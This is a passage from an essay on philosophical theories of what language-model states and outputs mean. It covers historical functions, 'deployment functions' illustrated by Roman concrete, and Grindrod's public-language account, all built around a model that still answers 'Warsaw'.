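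A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrates the difficulty with two models that have identical weights. One was pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while the other was only pre-trained and reached the same weights by coincidence. Any intervention would have the same effect on both, but only the first has a history of feedback from people. If that feedback gave the first model a world-directed function that pre-training could not give, then its "Warsaw" is a mistake and the second model's is not, even though no experiment on the finished models could reveal the difference.

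Experimenters can also miss contents they didn't think to look for. Chen and colleagues tested for latitude and longitude, which are human ways of dividing up the world. In their later essay, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training might lead it to track features that match no human concept. The pattern that seems to represent Warsaw might then represent neither the city nor the word.

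### Functions from present use

People who study today's models may wonder why training history should determine what the models represent if it leaves no trace that an experiment could detect. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, proposes replacing historical functions with "deployment functions". An AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them correctly, even if it was trained only to predict text, so its answer "Warsaw" is a mistake.

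A part of the system can also have a deployment function, which is whatever it does that contributes to what people use the whole system for. The philosopher Hurshman objected that engineers cannot give functions to parts of a network when they do not know what those parts do. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

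Deployment functions allow for error. If a part of the chatbot is supposed to carry information about capitals and fails to do so, it misrepresents them. What users want sets this standard, which Cummins's causal roles lacked. According to the paper, deployment functions also suit researchers better than historical functions, since researchers usually want to know why a model fails at its current job.

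This is a reasonable way to decide which failures engineers should care about, but it makes the content of a model's states depend on who is using it. A traveller may ask the chatbot for the capital, while a linguist asks the same question to find out what people usually write. The same internal state would be wrong for the traveller and right for the linguist. Like any appeal to designers' intentions, the proposal could not explain correctness in general. Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether a model's states could be about the world independently of how people interpret them, and deployment functions cannot provide that independence.

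### Meaning from the public language

The sentences a language model produces may have a meaning of their own, apart from anything its internal states represent. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand has not used it meaningfully. Grindrod thinks language models are different because they produce sentences of a language that already exists. He therefore turns from theories of thought to theories of how words have meaning, including Millikan's, and argues that a model's output can be meaningful even if its internal states represent nothing.

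He also applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people know the bearer of a name directly and sustain the practice of using it, while others can use the name by relying on them. Grindrod gives language models only the second role, so a model can use "Warsaw" to refer to the city but cannot sustain the practice as the city's inhabitants do.

Millikan's copying requirement excludes the ant's marks, as it excluded the glacier's scratches. But a model produces "Warsaw" because people wrote the word in the texts it learned from, and they had kept using it partly because it let them tell one another about the city. This is a reason to say that the model's answer became false when the capital moved.

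But a parrot also copies words, and Grindrod does not think it uses them meaningfully, so copying cannot be enough for meaningful use. A model's words fit the conversation in a way that a parrot's usually do not, although the octopus's replies would fit too. A sentence can also be false when nothing inside the object displaying it misrepresents anything. An old railway timetable is wrong about when the trains leave after the schedule changes, but nothing inside the paper it is printed on represents trains. Likewise, the falsity of "Warsaw" is no evidence that anything inside the model misrepresents Poland.
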